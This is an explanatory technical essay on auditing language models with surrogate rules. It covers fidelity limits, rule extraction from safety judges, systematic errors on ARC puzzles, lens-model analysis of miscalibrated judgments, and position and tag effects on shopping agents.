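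The third case sets an upper limit. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and, on every input, gives its preferred one 90% of the time. The best possible fixed rule always predicts the preferred answer, and its expected fidelity is 90%. A higher score can only be luck. If the experimenter runs the model twice on the same input, the two answers agree when both are the preferred one or both are the other:

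$$0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$$

So a rule with 88% fidelity predicts the model's next answer better than the model's previous answer does, and has almost no room to improve.

With a real model, the experimenter can measure the self-agreement $a$ but doesn't know the upper limit. For two possible answers, the limit lies between

$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If $a$ is 0.82, the limit is between 82% and 90%. It is 90% if the model is equally inconsistent on all inputs, as in the example. It is 82% if the model always gives the same answer on 64% of inputs and is equally likely to give either answer on the rest. Asking each question many times would show which case is closer.

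This invented model would give the same answer three times in a row on 73% of inputs, and some real models are less consistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 compared each pair of replies three times and gave the same judgment every time in only 61.3% of cases. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found much higher rates for two small judges that rated single replies, 97.3% for LLaMA-3-8B and 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B.

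Much of the variation between runs comes from the temperature setting. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had language models score essays at a temperature of 0.7 and attributed between 38% and 100% of the variation to that setting, depending on the model. Self-agreement measured at temperature zero would therefore set too high a limit on fidelity for a service that runs at 0.7.

High self-agreement shows only that a model behaves consistently. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, were highly repeatable but strongly influenced by which reply came first. A surrogate could copy such a judge very closely, including this bias.

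### "Because" and "despite" in a safety judge

In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025), Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues at IBM extracted rules from two safety judges, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's LlamaGuard. Safety judges label prompts as harmful or harmless so that other software can block the harmful ones. The researchers' first algorithm, CLoVE, explains single verdicts, and their second, GloVE, merges these explanations into rules for the whole judge.

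In one example, a cook asks how to cut the heads off some fish, and the judge wrongly calls the request harmful. CLoVE has a separate language model propose concepts in favour of each verdict. LIME, the local method that weights the words of an input, then finds that "cut off" pushed the judge towards harmful, while "fish" and "cooking" pushed it towards harmless. CLoVE next prompts a language model to check whether these words support each proposed concept, and drops the concepts they don't support. The remaining concepts form a one-sentence explanation that the judge found the request harmful because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and the genuine inquiry.

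GloVE collects the explanations and links each "because" concept to the "despite" concepts that appeared with it. It then groups concepts with similar meanings and has a language model suggest several names for each group, such as "violence" for "cutting off heads" and "stabbing". A program called FactReasoner estimates how likely each concept is to imply each name, and GloVE picks the name that the most concepts imply with a probability above a threshold $t$. It merges those concepts under the new name, keeps their links, and repeats the process.

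The checks limit how far a name can drift from the concepts it replaces, but the guarantee weakens with every round. After $n$ rounds with a threshold of $t$, it includes the factor $t^n$, which is only 0.59 when $t = 0.9$ and $n = 5$.

A finished rule might be "harmful if violence, despite cooking or fiction." It applies only if the prompt contains violence and at least one of the "despite" concepts. A request for violence with neither concept would need another rule.

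Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that finds influential words and fits a decision tree to them. The table gives the fidelity of both.

| Data set | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
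| OpenAI Moderation | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE is ahead on six data sets and tied on one. For LlamaGuard, the word tree is ahead on five of the seven, but four of those leads are only two to four points. Leads that small mean little, because when Gajcin and colleagues ran GloVE on Granite Guardian and the OpenAI data again for another comparison, they got 74% instead of 83%.

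The highest scores are the least informative. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes the 100 SimpleSafetyTests prompts and the 239 HarmBench prompts as all harmful. A competent judge calls nearly all of them harmful, so a program that always returns "harmful" would match it nearly every time. In one test, Gajcin and colleagues removed the FactReasoner check, and the resulting rules disagreed with Granite Guardian on every SimpleSafetyTests prompt. Since only two verdicts are possible, those rules presumably always returned "harmless", and always returning "harmful" would have matched the judge on every prompt. GloVE's 95% is far above the word tree's 22%, but a program that always returns "harmful" would probably score higher.

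The other data sets have a more even mix of safe and harmful prompts. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports 1,158 safe and 522 harmful prompts in the OpenAI data, and 250 safe and 200 harmful in XSTest. These counts use the correct labels, but the baseline depends on how many prompts the judge labels safe or harmful, which has to be worked out from a second score.

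That score, F1, combines the share of the rule's "harmful" verdicts that the judge agrees with and the share of the judge's "harmful" verdicts that the rule finds. Without the FactReasoner check, the rules for LlamaGuard on the OpenAI data had a fidelity of 73% and an F1 of zero. They never matched a "harmful" verdict, so all the agreement came from prompts that LlamaGuard called harmless. A program that always returned "harmless" would have had a fidelity of at least 73%, compared with 56% for the full GloVE. On XSTest, a similar calculation from the word tree's scores gives a fidelity of about 61% for a program that always returns the same answer, about the same as GloVE's 60%.

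These baselines are approximate because some of the published figures are inconsistent. For example, an F1 of 0.99 on SimpleSafetyTests is impossible with a fidelity of 95%. GloVE's F1 on the OpenAI data also implies more "harmful" verdicts from LlamaGuard than the 73% allows. Different runs may have used different samples.

The clearest success is Granite Guardian on SafeRLHF, where GloVE's rules reached 84% fidelity and an F1 of 0.87. Given those scores, a constant answer could have matched at most about three quarters of the judge's verdicts, even allowing for rounding, so the rules must have captured something about how the judge distinguishes these prompts.

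### Whether people can use the rules

A surrogate should also help a reader predict the model. Gajcin et al. gave 18 IBM colleagues the rules from either GloVE or the word tree and asked them to predict a judge's verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the word-tree group 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The GloVE group found its rules somewhat more useful.

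Gajcin and colleagues conclude that participants struggled to understand the highly faithful rules, and that greater fidelity makes rules harder to read. They may be right, but the study can't establish it. Each group had nine participants, so each percentage is based on 90 predictions and has a standard error of about five points. The rules' imperfect fidelity also limits how well participants can predict the judge's decisions. Somebody who applied GloVE's XSTest rules perfectly would match Granite Guardian about 74% of the time and LlamaGuard about 60%. If the judge in the study was LlamaGuard, the participants did as well as the rules allow.

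In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) try to avoid the trade-off with a surrogate that compares each text with typical example sentences. They claim that it is both faithful and understandable. Having people predict the model's answers, as IBM did but with larger groups, would be a good test of whether it is understandable.

### Rules built on internal readouts

J-Miner measures the trade-off between size and fidelity more precisely, but it needs the model's weights. Gao and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, for each of six binary classification tasks: spam, tweet sentiment, formality, film reviews, toxicity and sarcasm.

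J-Miner translates the activity in a copy's middle and later layers into words from the model's vocabulary as the copy processes a text. It keeps the three highest-scoring words for each layer and position. Each word that appears often enough becomes an on-off variable, except for words that give away the answer, such as "spam". For the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the active variables included "amazing" and "worse", neither of which is in the tweet. On average, a variable's word was in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where the variable was active.

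J-Miner ranks each variable $v$ by how differently it behaves under the classifier's two answers. If $\pi_1(v)$ and $\pi_0(v)$ are the shares of texts with each answer on which $v$ is active, the best rule that uses $v$ alone has a fidelity, averaged equally over the two answers, of

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\left|\pi_1(v)-\pi_0(v)\right|$$

If "click" were active on 80% of the messages that the classifier calls spam and on 10% of the others, this would be 85%. J-Miner takes the top variables and fits a weighted scorecard to the classifier's answers. Averaged over the six tasks, the held-out fidelity was:

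| Variables in the rule | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 76.7% | 81.1% | 85.0% | 87.1% | 88.8% | 89.9% | 91.3% |

Adding the first three variables to the rule raises fidelity by about eight points, while going from 16 variables to 64 raises it by only 2.5. A short rule therefore loses little fidelity. Gao and colleagues also tried and-or rules with at most five conditions, which averaged 86% fidelity.

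The test sets have equal numbers of texts with each correct label, and always giving the classifier's most common answer would match it 54% of the time on average, so class balance doesn't explain these scores. A scorecard with 16 literal words from the text matched the classifier on 71.7% of texts, compared with 88.8% for one with 16 internal variables. The advantage of internal variables varies by task. Literal words reach 92.3% for spam but 61% for toxicity, where internal variables reach 90.5%.

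The comparison favors the internal variables because the classifier has already processed much of the text by the time it computes them. A short rule that predicts answers from readouts doesn't imply that a short rule could predict them from the text. The variables' names can also mislead, since "Amazing" labels a pattern of activity that may have little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. Whether such a pattern causes the answer is a separate question.

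Gao and colleagues also show that fidelity can rise while the match with the internal variables gets worse. They trained a small text-reading network to predict the 16 variables without the classifier, then fed its predictions into the unchanged scorecard, which gave a fidelity of 91.1%. When they also trained the network to imitate the classifier's answers, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but the network predicted the variables less well, and its average F1 fell from 0.686 to 0.655. All 16 variables were right on only 17% of texts.

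### The classifier's 281 mistakes

The six classifiers were wrong on 281 of 3,300 test texts. These mistakes are the most informative cases, because on the other texts a rule that gives the correct answer also matches the classifier. J-Miner's rule reproduced 186 of the mistakes, or 66.2%. The rule based on literal words reproduced 143, or 50.9%, about as many as a coin toss would. J-Miner's rule matched the classifiers much less often on their mistakes than on the texts they got right, where it agreed with them about 90% of the time.

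Gao and colleagues then kept the same 16 variables but fitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's answers. The new rule matched the classifier almost as closely as the earlier one. It reproduced 179 of the mistakes, seven fewer than before, and its overall fidelity was 88.7% compared with 88.8%.

J-Miner's rule still contains something specific to the classifier. Both versions use variables from inside the classifier, which J-Miner selected for their link with the classifier's answers. If the classifier misreads a sarcastic headline, the variables probably reflect the misreading, and the rule will then repeat it with either set of weights.

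The result does show that overall fidelity is a poor way to distinguish copying a model from doing its task. A program that always gave the correct answer, with no knowledge of the classifiers, would have fidelity equal to their accuracy, which averages 92.0%. It would score higher than J-Miner's 16-variable rule while reproducing none of the classifiers' mistakes. This problem gets worse as the target model gets better at its task, and there are also fewer mistakes to test on. The spam classifier made only six, and J-Miner's rule reproduced three of them.

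### What an auditor should report

An auditor should report four figures alongside overall fidelity: the score of a majority rule, the model's agreement with itself, fidelity within each relevant subgroup, and fidelity on the model's errors.

The first two set the scale. If $F$ is the surrogate's fidelity, $B$ the score of always giving the model's most common answer, and $C$ the limit that the model's inconsistency imposes, then

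$$\frac{F-B}{C-B}$$

is the share of the possible improvement that the surrogate achieves. Take a fidelity of 88% and a limit of 90%. If the majority rule scores 60%, the surrogate achieves 93% of the possible improvement, but if the majority rule scores 85%, it achieves only 60%. The auditor should measure $C$ at the temperature that the deployed service uses, and give it as a range if self-agreement is the only evidence.

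Fidelity figures for subgroups need enough cases to be reliable. At a fidelity of about 90%, 100 cases from a group give a standard error of three percentage points. The auditor should state the number of cases with each figure, since a rule tested on only five cases from a group can match the model on all of them by chance.

Fidelity on errors can expose a fault that nobody suspected. The invented lender's model makes 300 mistakes, and the income rule reproduces none of them. An auditor who knew which applicants deserved a loan would see this even without having thought of newcomers.

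Many uses of language models, such as recommending hotels, have no correct answers to check against. An auditor could instead test whether the surrogate predicts other language models' answers as well as it predicts the target model's. If it does, it probably describes how language models in general choose hotels, and the auditor has learned little about the target in particular.

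## Systematic errors: mistakes that follow a rule

A systematic error is a mistake that recurs under conditions somebody can describe, such as when a sentence contains "not". A surrogate program can reproduce such an error because a programmer can write the condition into its code. Other errors have no such condition, and some answers aren't clearly wrong.

### Slips, gaps and defensible answers

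A random slip comes from chance in sampling tokens, and it usually disappears when someone repeats the question. Errors from a gap in knowledge persist. A model with no information about a town's population will keep getting it wrong, though perhaps with a different number each time. An experimenter can check for a gap by asking for the fact separately.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a model that made systematic errors about facts it had evidently learned. Two open-weight models, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, judged statements like "The city of Bokaro is in India" almost perfectly. But with negated statements like "The city of Bokaro is not in China", the base version of Apertus, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, rated the false ones as more likely to be true than the true ones. This pattern fits a rule that checks whether the city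 and the country belong together and ignores the "not", although Laubrock did not test that rule statement by statement. Further training on example dialogues corrected the error.

An error can also recur without following any wider rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models repeat false claims from their training data, and a surrogate for such an error would cover a single fact. The same paper suggests that some models may fail on "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" because the question is unlike their training data. If a model answered "lead" and also said that a pound of iron is heavier than a pound of wool, both mistakes would follow the rule of choosing the denser material.

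Finally, some questions have more than one reasonable answer. Someone who continues the series 2, 4 with 8 is doubling instead of adding two. If the answer key lists 6, this counts as an error, and a surrogate fitted to such "errors" would describe a sensible policy.

### One changed line

If a program reproduces a model's wrong answers, a user can use it to predict which questions the model will get wrong and what its wrong answers will look like. An error rate alone, such as 20%, isn't enough to predict either. Correct answers are less useful for finding such a program, because every sound method produces them.

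Wrong answers are most informative when there are many ways to be wrong. A yes-or-no task has only one wrong answer, so a poor rule will often produce it by chance. A chance match is much less likely on a grid of nine cells in ten colours, which can be filled in a billion ways. LeGris and colleagues used this in their work on ARC puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from examples and answers with a whole grid. They call their method Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis (BCSS).

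BCSS starts from a correct program for the puzzle, written in a small language with 160 functions for handling grids. One of the puzzles asks the solver to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. In simplified code, the correct program amounts to this:

```python
def solve(grid):
    shapes = find_shapes(grid)
    odd = least_common(shapes)
    return paint(shapes, odd="red", others="blue")
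```

Changing the third line to `odd = rightmost(shapes)` produces the most common wrong answer. This rule works on the first two examples, where the odd shape is also the rightmost one, but fails on the third. The people who gave this answer may have settled on the rule after two examples without checking the third. If they are using this rule, they will also paint the rightmost shape red in a new grid where the odd shape is on the left.

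For each wrong answer, a Gemini model proposes 15 sets of edits: five limited to two lines, five to four lines and five to eight. Software deletes every line that no longer affects the output, then runs the program and keeps it if it reproduces the wrong answer. In grids of ten or more cells, up to two cells may differ. On the puzzles with hand-written programs, this allowance raises the share of people's errors reproduced from 45.9% to 52.5%.

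### What the edited programs have in common

LeGris and colleagues applied BCSS to Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, two open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They tested GPT-OSS at its high, medium and low reasoning-effort settings. Each model answered 400 puzzles ten times.

| Solver | Correct answers | Wrong answers reproduced | Extra shortening | Programs that fit some examples | Programs that fit all examples |
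|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 14.7 points | 33.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72.3% | 54.4% | 15.3 points | 33.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51.0% | 59.3% | 21.1 points | 19.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25.0% | 62.8% | 24.5 points | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| People | 59.9% | 52.5% | 13.9 points | 22.1% | 1.8% |

Before calculating the shares of wrong answers reproduced, LeGris and colleagues removed copies of a grid from the puzzle and answers within two cells of the correct one. Most of these near misses are probably misclicks when people make them, but language models don't click, so a few of theirs may be small systematic errors, such as a border one cell too short. The shares also exclude answers without a usable grid, which made up 36% of GPT-OSS's wrong answers at high effort. Of all wrong answers, BCSS reproduced 37% for Qwen, 31% for GPT-OSS at high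 effort, and about half for GPT-OSS at medium and low effort.

The edited programs tend to be shorter than the correct ones. In one puzzle, the correct program tries eight rotations and reflections to find the one that fits its surroundings, while the programs for two common wrong answers always use the same one, which makes fourteen lines unnecessary. But BCSS can only replace or delete lines, so it favours short programs whatever the error. To measure this effect, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure with the correct answer in place of the wrong one. The programs for people's errors were 19.1% shorter than the originals, compared with 5.2% in the control. The difference of 13.9 percentage points is the "extra shortening" in the table.

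This control probably removes only part of the method's own effect. A program that must give the correct answer needs most of its working parts, but one that must give a wrong answer can lose several, even if that answer followed no rule. A stricter control would use arbitrary wrong grids.

LeGris and colleagues conclude that less capable models, and models that reason less, fall back on simpler rules. Extra shortening rises from 15.3 to 24.5 points as GPT-OSS's effort falls, and it also rises when the comparison uses the same 56 puzzles throughout. However, the share of programs with no recognisable relation to the correct one also grows, from 9.7% at high effort to 33.4% at low. Among programs for people's errors, this type is about 46% shorter than the original, a much larger reduction than for any other type. If the same holds for GPT-OSS, these programs account for most of the nine-point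 increase, and low effort may produce more answers with no clear rule rather than simpler versions of the right one.

The last two columns of the table come from running each edited program on the puzzle's own examples. A third of the programs for Qwen reproduced some but not all of the examples, as the rule about the rightmost shape did. Another 7.3% reproduced all of them but still gave the "wrong" final answer. Such answers are defensible because the puzzle is ambiguous, and they are more common in the two strongest configurations.

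When people's rules fit only some of the examples, they fit the first ones more often than the last ones (41% to 17%). People may stop checking early, or puzzle designers may put the simplest examples first. Across all puzzles, GPT-OSS's rules show a similar pattern, but Qwen's don't (29% to 28%).

### The wrong attribute

The most common type of error is applying the right operation to the wrong property, such as choosing the odd shape by position instead of by how common it is. On the 56 puzzles that people and every model configuration got wrong at least once, these errors made up 64% of the reproduced errors for Qwen, and 62%, 49% and 43% for GPT-OSS at high, medium and low effort. A surrogate describes this type of error particularly well because the correction is often a single named feature.

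The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned the types, so the shares depend on its judgement. LeGris and colleagues checked the process with 148 planted errors of known type. BCSS found a program for all but one of them, though it recovered the exact planted program in only about two thirds of cases, and the final label was right for 76%. Programs of different types can produce the same wrong answer. Suppose a puzzle turns single cells into squares of a new colour, and in the wrong answer the centre cell keeps its old colour. One program that produces this grid recolours only the background cells around the centre, and another omits the step that fills in the square. Most planted errors changed only one line, while people's errors needed nearly three on average, so the labels for real errors may be less reliable.

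The same difficulty affects any single explanation. For the model errors that programs reproduced, BCSS found an average of about four programs per error. These programs produce the same output on the grid they were chosen to match but may produce different outputs on other grids, so an experimenter who wants to predict new mistakes has to find a grid where their outputs differ.

Some of the errors that BCSS couldn't reproduce may still follow a rule. The rule may be more elaborate than the correct one, which BCSS handles poorly because its edits replace lines and don't add any, or it may need more than eight edits. Other errors may follow no coherent rule. The 51.5% for Qwen is therefore not an estimate of the share of its errors that are systematic. It isn't a firm minimum either, because some of the programs may match by luck.

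### When the weights are wrong

In the puzzle errors, one feature often replaces another completely. Many judgments instead combine a number of weak clues, and a judge can go wrong by giving too much weight to some and too little to others. The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study human judgment, measures this. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) writes a judgment as

$$J = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i C_i$$

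where $J$ is the judgment, $C_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $\beta_i$ is the weight that the judge gives it, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. This is the same kind of surrogate as a weighted scorecard. The lens model adds a second weighted sum, fitted to the truth instead of the judgments, and compares the two.

The comparison uses the lens model equation:

$$r_a = R_e R_s\,G + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

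- $r_a$, the achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- $R_e$ is how well a weighted sum of the features can predict the truth.
- $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum of the same features can predict the judge's answers. It plays a role similar to fidelity.
- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of the two sums. It is 1 if the judge weights the features as the truth requires, and negative if the judge tends to weight them the wrong way round.
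- $C$, without a subscript, is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge picks up something useful that the listed features miss.

Suppose $R_e$ is 0.56, $R_s$ is 0.7 and $C$ is zero. A judge with perfect weights then has an achievement of 0.39. If $G$ is −0.6, the achievement is −0.24, which is worse than guessing. If this judge becomes more consistent, with an $R_s$ of 0.9, the achievement falls further to −0.30. An error rate alone couldn't distinguish this judge from one who guesses badly by chance.

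*Whose Alignment?* cites a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth in which human judges also systematically gave features the wrong weights.

### Formal style and long reviews

Laubrock applied the lens model to language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One task was to judge whether a German chat message came from a person or an AI. Students wrote 61 of the 300 messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the rest. For each message, Laubrock took the difference between the log probabilities the model gave to the answers "AI" and "human", and related it to 34 properties of the message, such as word length and readability.

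Most of the post-trained models weighted these properties in the opposite direction to their validity. On held-out messages, $G$ was −0.49 for Gemma 3 4B, −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B, −0.61 for Qwen3 8B and −0.57 for Apertus after its first stage of post-training. Long words, adjectives and nouns made several of these models more likely to answer "AI", but in this collection the students used more long words and adjectives than the AI systems did. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and elaborate.

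Post-training can't be the whole cause, because Qwen3 already had a $G$ of −0.53 before it, and OLMo 2 moved the other way, to +0.37. The models were also small, with 4 to 12 billion weights. In a pilot test, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled few of the AI messages as AI, but its confidence ratings ranked the messages in the right direction. The ratings from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini ranked them in reverse.

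An auditor who saw only the models' answers could easily have missed the error. In 23 of 36 combinations of model version and text type, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. A surrogate fitted to those answers would have returned the same answer for every text. The weights showed up only in the probabilities, which many providers don't return.

The second task used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half by guests and half by paid writers who had never stayed there. After post-training, all four models that Laubrock analysed with the lens model treated long, detailed reviews as more likely to be genuine, although these features had almost no correlation with whether a review was genuine (0.03). The models made no use of the most informative feature, first-person pronouns, which had a correlation of −0.33. $G$ stayed positive in this task, so the weights were poor but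 not reversed. Post-training lowered $G$ from 0.83 to 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B and raised it from 0.17 to 0.53 in Qwen3.

Before post-training, the models used a different shortcut, judging favourable reviews more trustworthy than unfavourable ones. Whether a review was favourable explained between 41% and 90% of the variation in their judgments. Post-training largely removed this shortcut from every model except OLMo 3, but it did not make the judgments reliable.

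To check whether the information was missing inside the models, Laubrock trained probes on their internal activity to tell the two kinds of text apart. The probes had a $G$ of 0.69 to 0.78 for the chats and 0.97 to 0.99 for the reviews. Laubrock points out that this is expected, because the probes learned from the correct labels. It shows that the information was present, but not that the models used it. Classifiers that only counted words did about as well, so the information was also easy to find in the text itself.

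The fitted weights also don't prove that word length caused the answers, because long words tend to occur with nouns and difficult sentences. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) describes a more direct test, which changes only one feature of a scenario, for example by swapping the track records of two sources. A separate question checks whether the model can identify the source with the better record. If it can, but the swap barely changes its decision, the model is giving the track record too little weight rather than failing to recognize which one is better.

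### Can a flexible search explain any mistake?

BCSS receives the wrong answer before it proposes a program, and eight edits can change much of a short program, so the search might find a "rule" even for a meaningless answer. It can't reproduce every answer, since it fails on about half of the errors, but the errors it does reproduce might simply be the easiest ones to match.

The partly matching programs may not be independent support, even though BCSS doesn't require a program to fit any of the puzzle's examples. Every edited program starts from one that fits all the examples, and some edits leave part of that behaviour intact. The prompt also asks Gemini what "alternative or partial rule" the solver may have inferred, which could steer it towards programs of this kind.

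Repeated answers offer better evidence, because a wrong answer that follows a rule should come up more often than one that doesn't. Qwen's 296 reproduced answers contained 197 different grids, so each grid appeared 1.5 times on average. Its other 279 answers contained 260 different grids, which appeared 1.07 times each on average. BCSS made extra attempts for grids that Qwen repeated, which exaggerates the gap. For people's answers, it made the same number of attempts for every grid, and there was still a smaller gap, with reproduced grids appearing 1.43 times on average and the rest 1.17 times. Small grids are easier both to repeat and to match, which may explain part of the gap.

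Two further tests would answer the sceptic more directly. The first would give BCSS arbitrary wrong grids and count how many it can reproduce. If it reproduced 5% instead of 50%, luck would be a poor explanation. The second would run each edited program on new grids for the same puzzle and check whether it predicts the model's next mistake. LeGris and colleagues report neither test, so their programs are well-supported guesses about single answers but are untested as predictions.

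Laubrock made a similar prediction in a different setting. He trained the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 news articles with correct labels for human or AI authorship. The model was excellent at classifying news but worse than chance on chat messages. One possible rule was that it applied the signs of AI authorship in news to chats, where they indicate human authorship.

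To test this, Laubrock fitted a probe to separate human from AI news in the original model and applied it unchanged to the chats. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the retrained model's answers, compared with 0.04 for a model trained on random labels. A classifier that used only the words of the news articles, with no access to the model's internals, had correlations of 0.32 for the retrained model and 0.07 for the random-label one.

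Neither classifier had seen the model's answers to the chats, so flexible fitting to those answers can't explain the match. The test is weaker in one respect, because Laubrock already knew that the model got the chats backwards. But he didn't know which messages it would misjudge most, and the news probe predicted much of that.

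## Recommendation heuristics: which features move a choice

Recommendations usually have no correct answer, so an auditor looks for recommendation heuristics rather than systematic errors. A recommendation heuristic is a rule that picks one option from a list using a few features and ignoring the rest, such as "take the best-rated hotel under 150" or "take the first option".

There is good evidence for such a rule if changing a feature it uses, with everything else held constant, changes the choice as the rule predicts, and changing a feature it leaves out makes little difference. A company's description of its own policy can suggest rules to test but doesn't meet this standard. For example, OpenAI's *Using shopping research in ChatGPT* lists availability, price, quality and whether a merchant makes the item or is its main seller among the factors used to rank merchants. It gives no weights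 and doesn't present the list as complete.

### Two rules that fit the same log

The obvious source of evidence is a log of past recommendations. Suppose a travel site has 200 logged requests in which its language model chose between two hotels. Because the site sorts mainly by price, the first hotel was also the cheaper one in 196 of them. The rule "choose the first" matches 180 of the model's choices (90%), and "choose the cheaper" matches 176 (88%).

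The two rules give the same prediction in 196 cases, so the difference comes from the other four. In all four, the model picked the first hotel although it cost more, which looks like strong evidence against the price rule. If the model had a 90% chance of picking the cheaper hotel in each case, independently of the others, the probability of it picking the more expensive one in all four would be one in 10,000.

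But if a site that sorts by price put a more expensive hotel first, there must have been a reason. Perhaps those four hotels had much better ratings, and the model responded to the ratings. A log a hundred times as long would contain about 400 such cases, but they would probably have the same problem. The auditor could adjust for ratings if the log includes them, but not for a reason that nobody recorded.

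So the auditor writes 200 new queries and shuffles the order of the hotels, which puts the cheaper one first in 100 queries and second in the other 100. Now "choose the first" still matches 90% of the choices, while "choose the cheaper" matches 50%. The model picked the first hotel in 90 of the 100 queries where it was cheaper and in 90 of the 100 where it was more expensive, so price did not affect how often the model picked the first hotel.

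Shuffling works because a random order is unrelated to the ratings, the photographs and everything else about the hotels, including properties the auditor hasn't thought of. Randomizing also works for a "bestseller" badge, which shops tend to give to products that already sell well. If software assigns the badges at random, good and bad products are equally likely to get them.

### From weights to probabilities

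Counting matches works for two hotels and two rules. On a page with eight products that differ in price, rating and position, no simple rule may match very often, although several features clearly affect the choice. Researchers then usually fit a choice model, which gives every product a score and converts the scores into probabilities, much as a language model does for its tokens:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

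Here $U_j$ is the score of product $j$, and the sum runs over all the products on the page. The score comes from a weighted scorecard fitted to the recorded choices.

Suppose two products are identical except that one gets a bonus of 1.2 for its position. Since $e^{1.2}$ is about 3.32, the model picks that product with probability $3.32/(3.32+1)$, or 77%.

The effect of a bonus in percentage points depends on where the product starts. If a product has probability $p$ without a bonus $\beta$, its new probability is

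$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\beta}}$$

Adding a bonus of 1.2 to a product's log-odds raises its chance of being chosen from 10% to 27%, from 50% to 77%, or from 90% to 97%. A statement such as "first place adds 27 points" is therefore incomplete without the starting probability.

The formula also assumes that adding a third product never changes the ratio between two products' chances of being chosen, because that ratio depends only on their own scores. Human shoppers sometimes break this assumption when a shop adds a decoy, an unattractive option that makes a similar but better one look good. A language model might do the same, and the fitted weights would not show it.

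### Eight products on a page

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) uses a choice model to study shopping agents, language models that can operate a web page and buy things. The results page of its mock online shop shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and a general instruction to buy something good for a typical person, explains its reasoning and puts one product in the basket. It can't scroll or open a product's own page, so the experiment separates the final choice from skill at using a website.

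The researchers took eight real listings from Amazon in each of eight categories, from toilet paper to washing machines. For each category they generated 500 pages. On every page, software shuffled the products, handed out three tags at random ("Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a warning that only a few items remained) and changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. In the October 2025 version of the study, they fitted a separate equation to each of three models, using between 3,756 and 3,953 choices per model. All three ran without extended reasoning. The score of product $j$ on page $i$ is

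$$U_{ij} = \text{position}_{ij} + \text{tags}_{ij} + \beta_1\ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + \beta_2\,\text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_3\ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \theta_j$$

where $\theta_j$ is a constant for each product. The logarithm means that the equation treats equal percentage changes in price alike, so a 10% discount counts the same for toothpaste as for a washing machine.

The table shows how each change affects the chance that the model picks a product it would otherwise pick 10% of the time. Allouah and colleagues report the figures for the rating and for the "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" tags, and the other figures follow from their weights.

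| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Warning of low stock | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

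The stock warning had a statistically significant effect only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every other effect in the table was significant and had the same direction for all three models, but the sizes differed a lot. Gemini responded most to the shop's endorsement, and GPT-4.1 responded most to ratings.

The models differ even more in which columns they pick from, and "choose the first" is a fair description only of GPT-4.1's tendency on this page. If all eight products were identical, a model that ignored position would pick each one 12.5% of the time. According to the fitted weights, GPT-4.1 would pick the top left product 37% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 would pick it only 11% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would most often pick the second product in the top row (27%), and Gemini would most often pick the third (20%).

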